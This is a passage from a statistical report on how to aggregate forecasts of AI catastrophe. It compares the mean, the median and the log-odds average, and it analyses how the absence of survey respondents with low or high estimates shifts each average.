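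The usual justification for extremising is that each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when extremising is exactly right. Suppose two forecasters both start from 50%, one sees an image and the other a text, and the image and text are independent once the true answer is fixed. If both correctly arrive at 80%, someone who knew all the evidence would multiply their odds (4 × 4 = 16) and arrive at 94%. The mean, the median and the log-odds average all give 80%. Multiplying the two forecasters' odds is the same as extremising their log-odds average by a factor of 2.

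Multiplying two forecasters' odds is right only if both started from 50%. If they share some other prior probability, multiplying counts it twice, so Tammet and colleagues divide it out once. For example, if two people both start from 1% and learn nothing, their pooled estimate should still be 1%, but multiplying their odds without the correction gives 0.01%. For AI catastrophe, there is no agreed prior to divide out.

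The derivation also shows that the plain log-odds average is exactly right only under special conditions. It is right, for example, when two forecasters have seen the same evidence. It is also right when two forecasters start from 50%, have independent evidence, and each overstate their log-odds by a factor of two, because halving the sum cancels the exaggeration. With a hundred such forecasters, each would have to overstate their log-odds by a factor of a hundred.

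In practice, extremising has done well when analysts could tune it. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner et al. (2014) corrected each person's judgements for systematic over- or underconfidence, then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and gave better answers on 86% of the problems. In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) compared up to 21 methods on three collections of forecasts. An extremised mean was among the best on all three, while the log-odds average was middling on the collection where they could run every method. Most of the differences were too small to rank the methods firmly.

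Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that extremising worked because they chose its strength using the known outcomes, and because the average forecast was on the correct side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions. Pushing a group's forecasts further from 50% will usually help if the group is usually on the correct side, but it makes the forecasts worse on questions where the group is often on the wrong side. On Metaculus, extremising by a factor of 2.5 worsened the log score, while a factor of 1.5, tried later on recent questions, improved it.

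The choice of extremising factor can greatly change a catastrophe estimate. The five invented estimates at the start of this report had a log-odds average of 3.4%. Extremising lowers that to 0.65% with a factor of 1.5 and to 0.023% with a factor of 2.5. Nobody has a record of resolved AI catastrophes that could show which factor to use. If low estimates are missing from the group, it is also unclear what the factor is correcting.

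### When the arithmetic mean is right

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, defends the mean for decisions that depend on expected value. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and a gamble is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. One expert puts the chance of success at 10% and another at 0.1%. With the mean, 5.05%, the gamble's expected value is about 25, so it is the better choice. With the log-odds average, about 1%, its expected value is about 5, so the certain option is better.

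Ord then lowers the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The mean hardly moves, but the log-odds average falls to about 0.001%, and the gamble would look bad even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord finds this unacceptable because he thinks that if one of two credible experts gives a 10% chance of winning 500,000, the other's scepticism, however extreme, shouldn't make 10 the better choice.

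One reply is that calibrated experts would almost never disagree this much unless one of them had decisive information, in which case the extreme estimate deserves its influence. Ord answers that scientists do report such numbers, because they calculate a probability of 10⁻¹² from a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. This matters for catastrophe estimates because their log-odds average depends heavily on people who give one in a billion. That is a strength if their figures reflect evidence, but a serious weakness if the figures come from a model whose chance of being wrong is far higher than one in a billion.

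Both sides accept the mean when exactly one of the estimates is right and nobody knows which, because the rules of probability then require it. Tammet and colleagues illustrate this with a claim about "Cambridge" that is 30% likely to be true if it refers to the English city and 80% likely if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally probable, the claim is 55% likely to be true, which is the mean. Catastrophe estimates might fit this pattern if the disagreement comes from a few incompatible views of how AI will develop, but they fit it less well if each person weighed several such views before answering.

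Another of Ord's examples shows that some uses of a probability call for a different average altogether. Two experts estimate the annual chance that an institution fails, again at 10% and 0.1%, and the question is how long it will last. The mean, 5.05% a year, implies about 20 years. The log-odds average, about 1%, implies about 100. Ord prefers to calculate the expected lifespan under each expert's estimate, 10 years and 1,000 years, and average those, which gives 505 years. That corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.2%, lower than either of the usual averages. Averaging the probabilities first discards the possibility that the institution is very safe, which accounts for nearly all of its expected lifespan.

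### The three cards

Ord also constructed a case in which every average fails. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to Alice, Bob and Carol. The highest card wins. Alice and Bob look at their own cards and privately write down the chance that Carol will win.

Alice and Bob both write 50%. Neither can be holding the king, since whoever held it would have written 0%. So Carol has the king and is certain to win. But the mean, median and log-odds average of the two forecasts are all 50%, and extremising doesn't change that. If Alice and Bob had given the same two forecasts for the toss of a fair coin, 50% would have been correct.

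No formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both cases, because the cases differ in how the forecasters' information combines. In the card game, Alice's answer raises the chance that Carol wins from a third to a half, and Bob's raises it from a half to certainty, so the second forecast adds more than the first. Averages tend to work better where each extra forecast adds less than the one before, as when people have read mostly the same material. That seems to describe most people who estimate AI risk, but it is an assumption that we can't check from their estimates alone.

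### Scoring rules

Neyman and Roughgarden base the choice of average on the rule for scoring forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier and log scores are both proper, and each has a matching average.

Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about a question except that one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Copying one of them at random gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Reporting the mean, 30%, gives 0.49 and 0.09, an improvement of 0.04 either way. No other probability guarantees as large an improvement.

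Under the log score, copying an expert at random gives an expected penalty of 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. Reporting 25%, the log-odds average of the two forecasts, lowers these penalties to 1.386 and 0.288. That improvement of about 0.11 either way is the largest that any single report can guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden prove more generally that the mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement under the Brier score and the log-odds average gives it under the log score.

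The result lets people choose an average according to which errors they think matter. If a catastrophe happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% receive nearly the same Brier penalty (0.980 and 0.9998), but their log penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. Someone who thinks the difference between 1% and 0.01% is important has a reason to prefer the log score, and therefore the log-odds average, while someone who considers both "close to zero" can use the mean. The result doesn't match the median to any scoring rule. It also doesn't show which average will be more accurate over many questions. On Metaculus, the log-odds average beat the mean even on the Brier score.

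### Why report medians?

Rose Hadshar, presenting the XPT's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, focuses on medians. The standard argument for this is that careless outliers barely move a median. Hanea and colleagues note that this helps only if the outliers don't lie in the direction of the truth. In their data, the median was often among the weaker methods. They take this as some evidence that outliers carry useful information, particularly when people have kept to an unusual estimate after discussing it with others.

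Whether outliers deserve influence depends partly on who gave them. The XPT provides some unusual information on this because it rewarded participants for predicting what others in the tournament would forecast, a technique called reciprocal scoring. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. For AI experts, the corresponding medians were 0.24% and 3%. The choice of weights also mattered more than the formula on Metaculus, where outcomes could confirm it. Nobody yet knows whether people who are good at predicting others' answers are also accurate about the end of the century. Hadshar notes that superforecasters may simply know one another's views well, and there were only five best-scoring AI experts.

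### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

These disagreements intensified in 2022 over "Dissolving AI Risk", an essay entered for a prize that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, had offered for arguments that might change its views on AI. The essay divided the route to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI into steps and used a survey of how likely people thought each step was, given the previous ones. It then generated thousands of synthetic forecasts by drawing one answer for each step and multiplying them. The geometric mean of odds of these forecasts was 1.6%, while their arithmetic mean was 9.65%, about six times as high.

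One critic argued that 1.6% couldn't be the right figure to bet with, and the prize had defined probability in terms of betting. The essay interpreted its results as a spread of worlds we might be living in, with a 33% chance that the risk is below 1% and an 8% chance that it is above 35%. When we are uncertain which world is the real one, the rules of probability require the mean. Suppose a bet has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, with equal probability, and a win pays 80 while a loss costs 20. At the mean of 25%, the bet gains 5 on average and a person should take it, but the log-odds average of 9% makes it look like an average loss of 11.

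The critic was willing to use the log-odds average at an earlier stage, to combine different people's answers about a single step, so the two sides were closer than their headline figures. They disagreed about whether a synthetic forecast represents a possible world or a possible forecaster. The essay's author replied that either average was only a summary and that the whole distribution mattered more. That is reasonable for planning, but the prize required a probability, and a sixfold difference is large enough to change the answer.

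Another commenter thought the choice of average was a minor fault compared with the assumption that answers to different steps are independent. Someone who thinks one step is likely probably thinks the others are likely too, but the synthetic forecasts combined optimistic answers from one person with pessimistic answers from another. The commenter would have multiplied each person's answers together first, then taken the log-odds average of the products.

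To see the effect of the assumption, suppose one respondent gives each of three steps a 90% probability and another gives each 10%.

| | Each person's own total | Answers mixed independently |
|---|---|---|
| Possible totals | 72.9% and 0.1% | eight combinations, from 0.1% to 72.9% |
| Mean | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| Log-odds average | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Mixing cuts the mean by two-thirds, because only one combination in eight is still all 90s, but it cuts the log-odds average by only a third. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, and the average of a sum stays the same however the parts are shuffled, so mixing has little effect on the log-odds average when probabilities are small. If the essay's respondents were consistently optimistic or pessimistic, the independence assumption probably lowered the 9.65% by more than it lowered the 1.6%. The commenter's objection is good, but correcting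 the assumption would tend to widen the gap between the averages and make the choice between them more important.

### Who is on the panel

The accuracy tests provide little evidence about which average works best for probabilities as low as many people's estimates of AI catastrophe. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament that produced Satopää and colleagues' data mostly asked about events more than a month but less than a year away, and its organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. The Metaculus analysis used estimates between 1% and 99%. In that range, an extreme forecaster can't move a log-odds average very far. Distinguishing between small probabilities would also require a vast number of questions. If an event's true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score only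 0.00008 worse than a forecast of 0.1%, about a hundredth of the mean's disadvantage on Metaculus.

The theoretical arguments don't have this limitation, but like the tests they take the list of estimates as given. External Bayesianity concerns the same people before and after the evidence. Ord's decision-maker has heard from both experts, and Neyman and Roughgarden guarantee an improvement over copying a random member of the panel, whoever is on it. All these arguments assume, in effect, that whether someone is on the panel doesn't depend on the answer they would give. In some of the tests the researchers made sure of this. Douven picked the 15 models before asking them anything, and for one of their collections Hanea and colleagues drew ten forecasts at random for each question. The organisers of a catastrophe survey can't ensure this even if they invite people at random, because they don't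 control who replies.

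## What happens to each average when people with low estimates are missing?

We can work out what the missing people's absence could do to each average without knowing what they would have answered. We start with truncation, where everyone with an estimate below a cut-off is missing. Truncation is sharper than most real selection, but it gives exact results, some of which hold for any distribution of estimates.

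### Results that hold for any population

Let s be the surviving share, so that the people who answer are the top share s of the population.

If only the share s of people with the highest estimates answer, half of them, or s/2 of the whole population, are above the observed median. The observed median is therefore the population's 1 − s/2 quantile. This is the 75th percentile if the lower half is missing and the 95th if only the top tenth answer. Among the XPT's nonzero estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, keeping only the top tenth would raise the median from 1% to 37%.

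How far the median moves depends only on the gap between those two quantiles. Suppose 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 50%. The median is 0.1%, but if three of the 51 are missing, it becomes 50%. A cluster of round answers near the middle, like ESPAI's at 5%, can keep the median from moving. The only general limit comes from the mean. At least a share s/2 of the population is at or above the observed median, so the observed median can't exceed 2/s times the population's mean, though this bound is usually too loose to be very useful.

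The mean has a much tighter limit. Write M for the population's mean, M′ for the survivors' mean and m for the mean of the missing estimates. Then

M = s·M′ + (1 − s)·m.

Probabilities can't be negative, so m is at least zero and M′ is at most M/s. Losing half the population can therefore at most double the mean, and losing a fifth can raise it by at most a quarter. The mean rose by almost exactly a quarter in both five-person groups at the start of this report.

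The same reasoning works for log-odds up to the last step. If L is the population's average log-odds, L′ the survivors' and ℓ that of the missing people, then

L′ − L = (1 − s)(L′ − ℓ).

Here ℓ has no lower limit, so neither side has an upper limit. If nine people estimate 5% and a tenth estimates one in a trillion, their mean is 4.5%, their median is 5% and their log-odds average is 0.44%. Without the tenth person, all three averages are 5%. The mean rises by a factor of 1.11, which is its limit of 1/0.9, the median doesn't change, and the log-odds average rises elevenfold. If the tenth person had said one in a trillion trillion, the log-odds average would have risen about 180-fold, and the changes in the mean and median would have been the same.

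### A bell curve of log-odds

These results show how far each average could move, but to find out how far it is likely to move, we need to assume something about how estimates are distributed in the population. A convenient assumption is that the log-odds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with centre μ and standard deviation σ (the "spread"). The probabilities then have a logit-normal distribution, "logit" being another word for log-odds.

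No real set of catastrophe estimates fits this bell curve exactly. People round their answers, some say zero, and the XPT's lower tail is longer than its upper one. But the curve has only two parameters, and it separates the effects of where opinion is centred and how widely it varies. Before any selection, the curve's median and average are both μ, so the median estimate and the log-odds average are the same probability. The mean is higher whenever that probability is below 50%.

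Let t be the log-odds of the cut-off. The formulas need its distance from the centre, counted in standard deviations:

α = (t − μ)/σ.

A negative α means that the cut-off is below the centre, so fewer than half the people are missing. Φ(α) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of α, which is the share of people missing, and s is therefore 1 − Φ(α). The height of the curve at α is φ(α). Finally, Φ⁻¹ runs Φ backwards: given a share, it returns the point on the curve that has this share to its left. With these symbols,

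rise in the average log-odds = σ·φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)),

rise in the median log-odds = σ·Φ⁻¹((1 + Φ(α))/2).

The second formula is the quantile result rewritten, because 1 − s/2 equals (1 + Φ(α))/2. To get the first, we average the positions u of everyone above α by adding up u·φ(u) from α to infinity and dividing by the surviving share. On a bell curve, u·φ(u) is minus the slope of φ at u, so the sum before dividing is φ(α), the curve's height at α.

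To convert either result into a probability, add the rise to μ and undo the logarithm, as before.

For a given surviving share, both rises are proportional to σ and don't depend on μ. If the lower half is missing (α = 0), the average log-odds rises by 0.80σ and the median log-odds by 0.67σ. The average rises further because truncation skews the remaining estimates: many are just above the cut-off, while a few are far above it and pull the average past the median.

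### Calculating the mean

There is no equally simple formula for the mean, because each person's log-odds must become a probability before we average. When the log-odds follow a bell curve, the integral for this average has no closed form, as Pirjol (2026) explains in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, so a computer has to approximate it. We can check the approximation at certain points where the exact value is known. When μ = −σ², for instance, the mean is ½e^(−σ²/2), so a population centred on log-odds of −4, or 1.8%, with a spread of 2 has a mean of ½e^(−2), or 6.8%.

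The mean of a truncated population then takes two more steps. We subtract what the missing people contributed to the population's mean and divide the rest by s. For a low cut-off, the missing contribution is easy to find from the series

p = o − o² + o³ − …,

where o is the odds, since each term has an exact answer under a bell curve. The series behaves badly near even odds, and at exactly 50% its running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, start from the same series and replace it with a better approximation for this reason.

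If nearly all the estimates that matter are small, there is a shortcut. Odds and probabilities are then nearly equal, and truncation multiplies the mean by about

Φ(σ − α) / (1 − Φ(α)).

The denominator is the share of people who remain after the cut-off, and the numerator is their share of the sum of everyone's probabilities. Gundersen (2024) derives the formula in *Expectation of the Truncated Lognormal Distribution* by weighting each person by the size of their estimate. This weighting moves the centre of a bell curve up by σ² without changing its width, and the numerator is the share of the shifted curve above the cut-off. Gundersen, who had not seen the equation before, checked it against a million simulated draws. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (2025) contains the same derivation, for compensating customers after cloud outages.

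The second curve also shows when the shortcut fails. Most of the total comes from people with log-odds around μ + σ², so the shortcut works only if the odds there are small. For a population centred on one in 10,000 with a spread of 1, μ + σ² is about −8.2 and the shortcut works. For a population centred on 2% with a spread of 2, μ + σ² is 0.11, which corresponds to a probability of 53%. The shortcut fails here because the odds are about twice the probability.

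In that second population, the shortcut is still nearly right at a cut-off of 1%, where it gives a factor of 1.55 instead of the true 1.54. People below 1% contribute almost nothing to the total on either scale, so both factors are close to 1/s. At a cut-off of 10%, the shortcut gives 4.4 instead of 3.8. At 50%, it gives 20 instead of 9, which would put the mean of the remaining people at about 147%.

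### One population, cut at 1% and at 10%

The worked example is a population whose estimates are centred on 2%, which in log-odds is μ = −3.89, with a spread of 2 on the same scale. Nine-tenths of its people give estimates between 0.08% and 35%.

Suppose everyone with an estimate below 1% is missing. The cut-off has log-odds t = −4.60, so α = (−4.60 + 3.89)/2 = −0.35. From tables of the normal curve, Φ(α) = 0.363 and φ(α) = 0.375. About 36% of the population is missing, and s = 0.637.

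- The average log-odds rises by 2 × 0.375/0.637 = 1.18, from −3.89 to −2.72. This converts to odds of 0.066, or 6.2%.
- For the median, (1 + 0.363)/2 = 0.681, and Φ⁻¹(0.681) = 0.47. The median log-odds rises by 0.94 to −2.95, or 5.0%.
- The whole population's mean is 7.29%, and the missing people contribute only 0.14 points of that. The survivors' mean is therefore 7.15/0.637, or 11.2%.

The same steps for other cut-offs give:

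| Cut-off | Surviving share | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | 7.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 63.7% | 11.2% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 19.8% | 27.8% | 21.1% | 25.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 66.2% | 63.8% | 68.1% |

For the two middle cut-offs, the changes from the full population are:

| Cut-off | Measure | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
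|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Points | +3.9 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| 1% | Ratio | 1.54 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10% | Points | +20.5 | +19.1 | +23.3 |
| 10% | Ratio | 3.8 | 10.5 | 12.6 |

In relative terms, the log-odds average rises most and the mean least. Leaving out everyone with an estimate below 1% triples the log-odds average but raises the mean by only about half. In percentage points, the three increases are much closer, and the mean, which started higher, rises more than the median at both cut-offs.

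Removing the 36% of people with estimates below 1% raises the mean by a small factor, 1.54. They account for only about 2% of the sum of all estimates, so nearly the same sum is divided among fewer people. If they had contributed nothing, the factor would have reached its limit of 1/0.637 = 1.57. Removing everyone below 10% takes away about a quarter of the sum, so the factor of 3.8 is further below its limit of 5.0.

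Leaving out those same 36% raises the log-odds average by 1.18. Their average log-odds is −5.96 (equivalent to 0.26%), which is 3.25 below the average for the people who remain. Multiplying that gap by the missing share, 0.363, gives the rise. The effect on the median falls between the other two because the median depends on how many people are missing but not on how low their estimates were.

This order doesn't always hold. In the ten-person example the median moved less than the mean, and it often will if many people near the middle give the same round number. But the mean can only rise by a large factor if a large share of the population is missing, while the log-odds average can rise a lot when only a handful of people are missing.

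### Why the three averages converge

Before anyone is removed from this population, the highest of the three averages is 3.6 times the lowest. Removing people with estimates below 1% reduces that ratio to 2.3, and raising the cutoff to 10% reduces it to 1.3. With a cutoff of 50%, the highest average is only 7% above the lowest. A reader who saw only the estimates left after the 10% cutoff might conclude that the choice of average hardly matters.

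As more low estimates are removed, the ratios between the averages get closer to 1, but the gaps in percentage points can widen. The gap between the mean and the median grows from 5.3 points with no cutoff to 6.2 with a cutoff of 1% and 6.7 with a cutoff of 10%, then shrinks to 2.5 with a cutoff of 50%. The gap grows at first because the lower cutoffs raise both averages, and the same proportional difference amounts to more percentage points when the averages are higher.

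The averages must converge somewhat as the cut-off rises, because every average of the survivors lies between the cut-off and 100%. In any population, they can differ by at most a factor of ten with a cut at 10%, and a factor of two with a cut at 50%. In the bell-curve population they converge much sooner than this requires, because truncation also makes the survivors' log-odds more alike. The standard deviation of the log-odds falls from 2 for the whole population to 1.34 with a cut at 1%, 0.93 at 10% and 0.69 at 50%. When people broadly agree, all reasonable averages give about the same answer, as they did for the three epidemiologists and polio.

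Chen (2011) proves in *A Partial Order on Uncertainty and Information* that confining people to a narrower range always reduces their spread if the distribution is "log-concave", and points out that this is not true in general. Log-concave means roughly that the logarithm of the curve never bends upwards. The normal and logistic curves qualify, as do many others that Bagnoli and Bergstrom have catalogued.

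As the cut-off rises, the survivors also end up closer to it. In this population, their average log-odds is 3.3 units above the cut-off when it is 0.1%, 1.9 units above at 1%, 1.1 at 10% and 0.76 at 50%. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) includes a proof that, for log-concave distributions, this gap never grows as the cut-off rises. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) adds a ceiling for the normal curve. If the cut-off is α standard deviations above the centre, the survivors' average is at most 1/α standard deviations above the cut-off. At the 50% cut-off α is 1.95, so the ceiling is 2/1.95, or 1.03 units. Under heavy selection, all three averages therefore largely reflect the cut-off rather than the population's centre.

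Removing people with low estimates can widen the gap between the averages. Suppose 98 people say 1%, one says 2% and one says 50%. Their mean is 1.5%, their median is 1% and their log-odds average is 1.05%, so the highest average is one and a half times the lowest. If the 98 are missing, the mean and median of the remaining two estimates are both 26%, more than twice the log-odds average of 12.5%. The gap widens because the 98 all agreed, and without them the averages depend only on two estimates that are far apart.

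A less artificial exception is the Pareto distribution, which economists use for the highest incomes. Its upper tail has the same shape wherever one cuts it. Suppose nobody's odds are below 0.1%, and a quarter of the people above any given level are also above twice that level. The mean is then about 0.20%, the median 0.14% and the log-odds average 0.16%. A cut at 0.2% removes three-quarters of the people and doubles all three averages, so they don't converge.

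Ramos Romero and Sordo Díaz (2001), in *The Proportional Likelihood Ratio Order and Applications*, measure inequality as economists do for incomes, by the share of the total that the poorest tenth, fifth and so on receive. They show that cutting off the low values makes the rest relatively more equal if the logarithms of the values have a log-concave distribution. Logarithms that follow a bell curve meet this condition. If the values follow a Pareto distribution, which is the borderline case, the cut leaves relative inequality unchanged. Estimates can't follow a Pareto distribution all the way up, because probabilities stop at 100%, but they could resemble one over the range below a few percent.

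So truncation usually brings the averages together, though similar averages aren't proof of truncation, since people who simply agree produce them too.

### A wider spread

A σ of 2 is small compared with the spread in the XPT, where the 5th and 95th percentiles of the nonzero estimates are 13.4 log-odds units apart. Those percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, which implies a σ of about 4. The next table keeps the centre at 2% but sets σ to 4, which puts 90% of the population between about 1 in 35,000 and 94%. The brackets give the change in percentage points and the ratio to the full-population value.

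| Cut-off | Surviving share | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 18.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 57.0% | 32.7% (+14.0, ×1.7) | 16.5% (+14.5, ×8.3) | 24.3% (+22.3, ×12) |
| 10% | 33.6% | 52.7% (+34.0, ×2.8) | 48.9% (+46.9, ×24) | 61.1% (+59.1, ×31) |

The ratios are in the same order as before, but they differ far more. When everyone with an estimate below 1% is missing, the log-odds average is twelve times too high, compared with three times for the narrower spread. The mean goes only from 1.5 to 1.7 times too high, mostly because more people are missing.

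The results for the two populations differ partly because the same cut-off removes a different share of each. Removing the lower half of each population gives a cleaner comparison. When the spread is 2, this multiplies the odds of the log-odds average by 4.9 and the odds of the median by 3.9. When the spread is 4, the factors are 24 and 15. The mean rises by a factor of only 1.91 at the smaller spread and 1.98 at the larger, and it cannot more than double at any spread.

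The mean is close to its limit here because it depends almost entirely on the share of people with high estimates. About 17% of the wider population give estimates above 50%, many of them far above, and these account for most of the 18.7% mean. People who think a catastrophe very unlikely lower the mean mainly by adding to the number of people it is divided by.

The averages also move closer together again as more people with low estimates are left out. The highest average is more than nine times the lowest in the full population, twice the lowest with the cutoff at 1%, and a quarter higher than the lowest with the cutoff at 10%.

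The ranking in percentage points is less stable. The mean moved further than the median at both main cut-offs when the spread was narrower, but less far when it was wider. So missing sceptics affect the median less than the mean only when the shift is measured in percentage points and opinion isn't too widely spread. The log-odds average moved the most percentage points in both populations, though not in the second five-person group at the start of this report.

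The log-odds average also overtakes the mean at a lower cut-off. With a spread of 2, it is below the mean at the 10% cut-off and passes it between 10% and 30%. With a spread of 4, it is eight percentage points above the mean at 10%, because more than half of the log-odds total comes from people who think a catastrophe is more likely than not. In a sample this selected, the log-odds average is the highest of the three figures, even though someone might choose it because it tends to be the lowest.

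## What if selection is gradual, or removes high estimates as well?

A sharp cut-off at 1% excludes someone who estimates 0.9% and keeps someone who estimates 1.1%, but real selection is probably smoother. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts with an estimated response rate of 10%. Its author suspects that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to respond and sceptics less likely, which would be a gradual form of selection. High estimates can be removed too, and that affects the three averages quite differently.

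### A chance of inclusion that rises with the estimate

Suppose each person's chance of being in the sample is proportional to their odds raised to some power k:

chance of inclusion = c × odds^k.

With k = 0 everyone is equally likely to appear, and a larger k means stronger selection. At k = 0.25, someone whose estimate has ten times the odds of another person's is 1.8 times as likely to appear. If people at 99% always answer, those at 50% answer 32% of the time, those at 2% answer 12% of the time, and those at 0.01% answer 3% of the time. The rule can't hold above 99%, because the chance of answering would exceed 1, but only about one person in 90,000 is above 99% in the worked population (centred on 2%, with a spread of 2).

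The effect on a bell curve is simple. The height of the curve at log-odds x is proportional to e^(−(x−μ)²/2σ²), and odds^k is e^(kx). Multiplying the two and completing the square gives

−(x − μ)²/2σ² + kx = −(x − μ − kσ²)²/2σ² + a constant.

This is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by kσ². Arratia and Goldstein (2009), in *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility*, derive the k = 1 case more intuitively. They build each value from a long series of coin tosses, each of which multiplies it by a factor slightly above or below 1. Selecting values in proportion to their size makes the larger factor slightly more likely at every toss. These small changes in probability add up to a definite shift, but the scatter of the tosses hardly changes. Survey statisticians use the same result when they sample clusters of people in proportion to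 cluster size, as in *Bayesian Inference under Cluster Sampling with Probability Proportional to Size* (2017).

In the worked population σ² is 4, so k = 0.25 raises everyone's position by one unit of log-odds and k = 0.5 raises it by two.

| k | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 13.8% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 23.7% | 13.1% | 13.1% |

The median and the log-odds average move together, whereas a sharp cut-off pushed them apart, so one constant would correct both. At k = 0.25, dividing the odds by e, or 2.72, turns 5.3% back into 2.0%. The same division overcorrects the mean, turning 13.8% into 5.6% when the true figure is 7.3%. In practice, the constant is hard to find. Selection of this kind leaves σ unchanged, so an analyst can estimate σ from the sample, but can't determine k from the sample alone.

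Gradual selection also inflates the mean more than truncation did, even when the median rises by about the same factor. Leaving out everyone below 1% multiplied the median by 2.5 and the mean by 1.54, while gradual selection at k = 0.25 multiplies them by 2.6 and 1.9. The mean rises more because gradual selection makes a person at 80% twice as likely to appear as a person at 20%, whereas a sharp cut at 1% treats them alike. When nearly all the estimates are small, the mean rises as much as the other two averages. In a population centred on one in 10,000 with a spread of 1, k = 0.25 raises all three by 28%.

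The shift is kσ², so doubling the spread quadruples it. With a spread of 4, k = 0.25 would move the median and the log-odds average from 2% to 53%, and the mean from 18.7% to 51%. These figures assume that the chance of answering keeps rising even among people extremely close to certainty, which is doubtful, so the true effect would probably be smaller. Still, if people with higher estimates are even slightly more likely to answer, the results are distorted much more in a divided population than in one that broadly agrees.

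This gives some support for splitting participants into academia, industry and AI safety, a precaution used in the survey of 111 experts. If people within each group agree more than the field as a whole does, selection shifts each group less. For a group centred on 2% with a spread of 1, k = 0.25 raises the median only to 2.6%. Calculating a figure for the whole field then requires knowing how large each group really is.

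### Several mild filters in a row

A catastrophe estimate may pass through several filters before it is published. The person giving it chooses a career, attends a conference or joins a mailing list, and decides whether to answer. In *Size bias for one and all*, Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013) treat selection with any non-negative weight in place of odds^k. Truncation is the special case where the weight is 0 or 1. They point out that successive selections combine by multiplying their weights, so the order makes no difference.

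When successive filters each weight people by their odds raised to a power k, the values of k add. With three filters of k = 0.1, a person with ten times another's odds is only 26% more likely to pass each one, which would be hard to notice. Together the filters have k = 0.3, which shifts the example population by 1.2 log-odds units and raises its median from 2.0% to 6.3%. That is slightly higher than the 6.2% log-odds average produced by removing everyone below 1%, who made up 36% of the population.

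If people with higher estimates are always at least as likely to appear, none of the three averages can be lower in the selected group than in the population, apart from the luck of the draw. Arratia and colleagues prove that selection in proportion to size never lowers the share of values above any given level, and the inequality behind their proof holds for any weight that never falls as the value rises.

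### Selection in proportion to the probability itself

Someone's motive to take part might depend on the harm they expect. If everyone agrees on the size of the loss, the chance of inclusion is then proportional to p.

Arratia and Goldstein illustrate this kind of selection with a cafeteria. Students report how many people sat at their table, and 20% say one, 30% two, 30% three and 20% four. Their average answer is 2.5, but the average table had only two people, because each table is counted once for every person sitting at it.

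For catastrophe estimates, each person's contribution to the average is p, and their weight is also p. The observed mean is therefore

E[p²]/E[p] = M + V/M,

where E[·] is the average over the whole population, M is the population's mean and V is the variance of its probabilities. In the group of five at the start of this report, the mean goes from 21.2% to 64%, mostly because the person at 80% now has three-quarters of the weight. In the worked population, E[p²] is 2.28% and E[p] is 7.29%, so the observed mean is 31.3%. The median becomes 25% and the log-odds average 24%.

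For small probabilities, this is nearly the same as k = 1, since p and the odds are nearly equal. For high probabilities, the effect is weaker because p levels off while the odds keep growing. The average log-odds rises by σ² × (1 − observed mean), or 2.75, instead of 4.

Selection in proportion to p is hard to reconcile with the answers ESPAI received. A person at 0.01% would be a thousand times less likely to answer than a person at 10%, and someone at exactly zero would never answer. In the worked population, fewer than one reply in a hundred would round to 0%, but at least one in twenty ESPAI respondents gave an answer that low. With k = 0.25, about one in nine replies in the worked population would round to 0%. The real population may differ considerably from the worked one, so we can't use this comparison to estimate k, but it makes weak selection more credible than selection in proportion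 to p.

The error in the mean has an exact form for every pattern considered so far. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets out the identity, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018:

error in the mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × SD.

Here f is the fraction of the population that answers, SD is the standard deviation of everyone's estimates, and ρ is the correlation between a person's estimate and whether they answer. If a person at 99% always answers and k = 0.25, f is 14%, SD is 13.2 percentage points, and ρ is 0.196. The error is 0.196 × 2.52 × 13.2, or 6.5 points, the difference between 7.3% and 13.8%. A correlation of about 0.2 is generally considered weak, but here it nearly doubles the mean. If people with high estimates are less likely to answer, ρ is negative and the mean is too low.

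### When high estimates are missing

Skulls recovered by archaeologists are a standard example of selection that removes high values. *On Weighted Distributions and Applications* (2020) recounts the statistician C. R. Rao's observation that larger skulls are more likely to break during burial and recovery. The intact skulls are therefore smaller on average than those of the original population.

Something similar could happen to catastrophe estimates. An AI researcher who comes to believe that the field will probably kill everyone may leave it and stop publishing at the conferences from which ESPAI draws its sample. The next table shows the effect of removing the top 5% of estimates from the worked population (those above about 35%) and from the version with a spread of 4 (those above about 94%).

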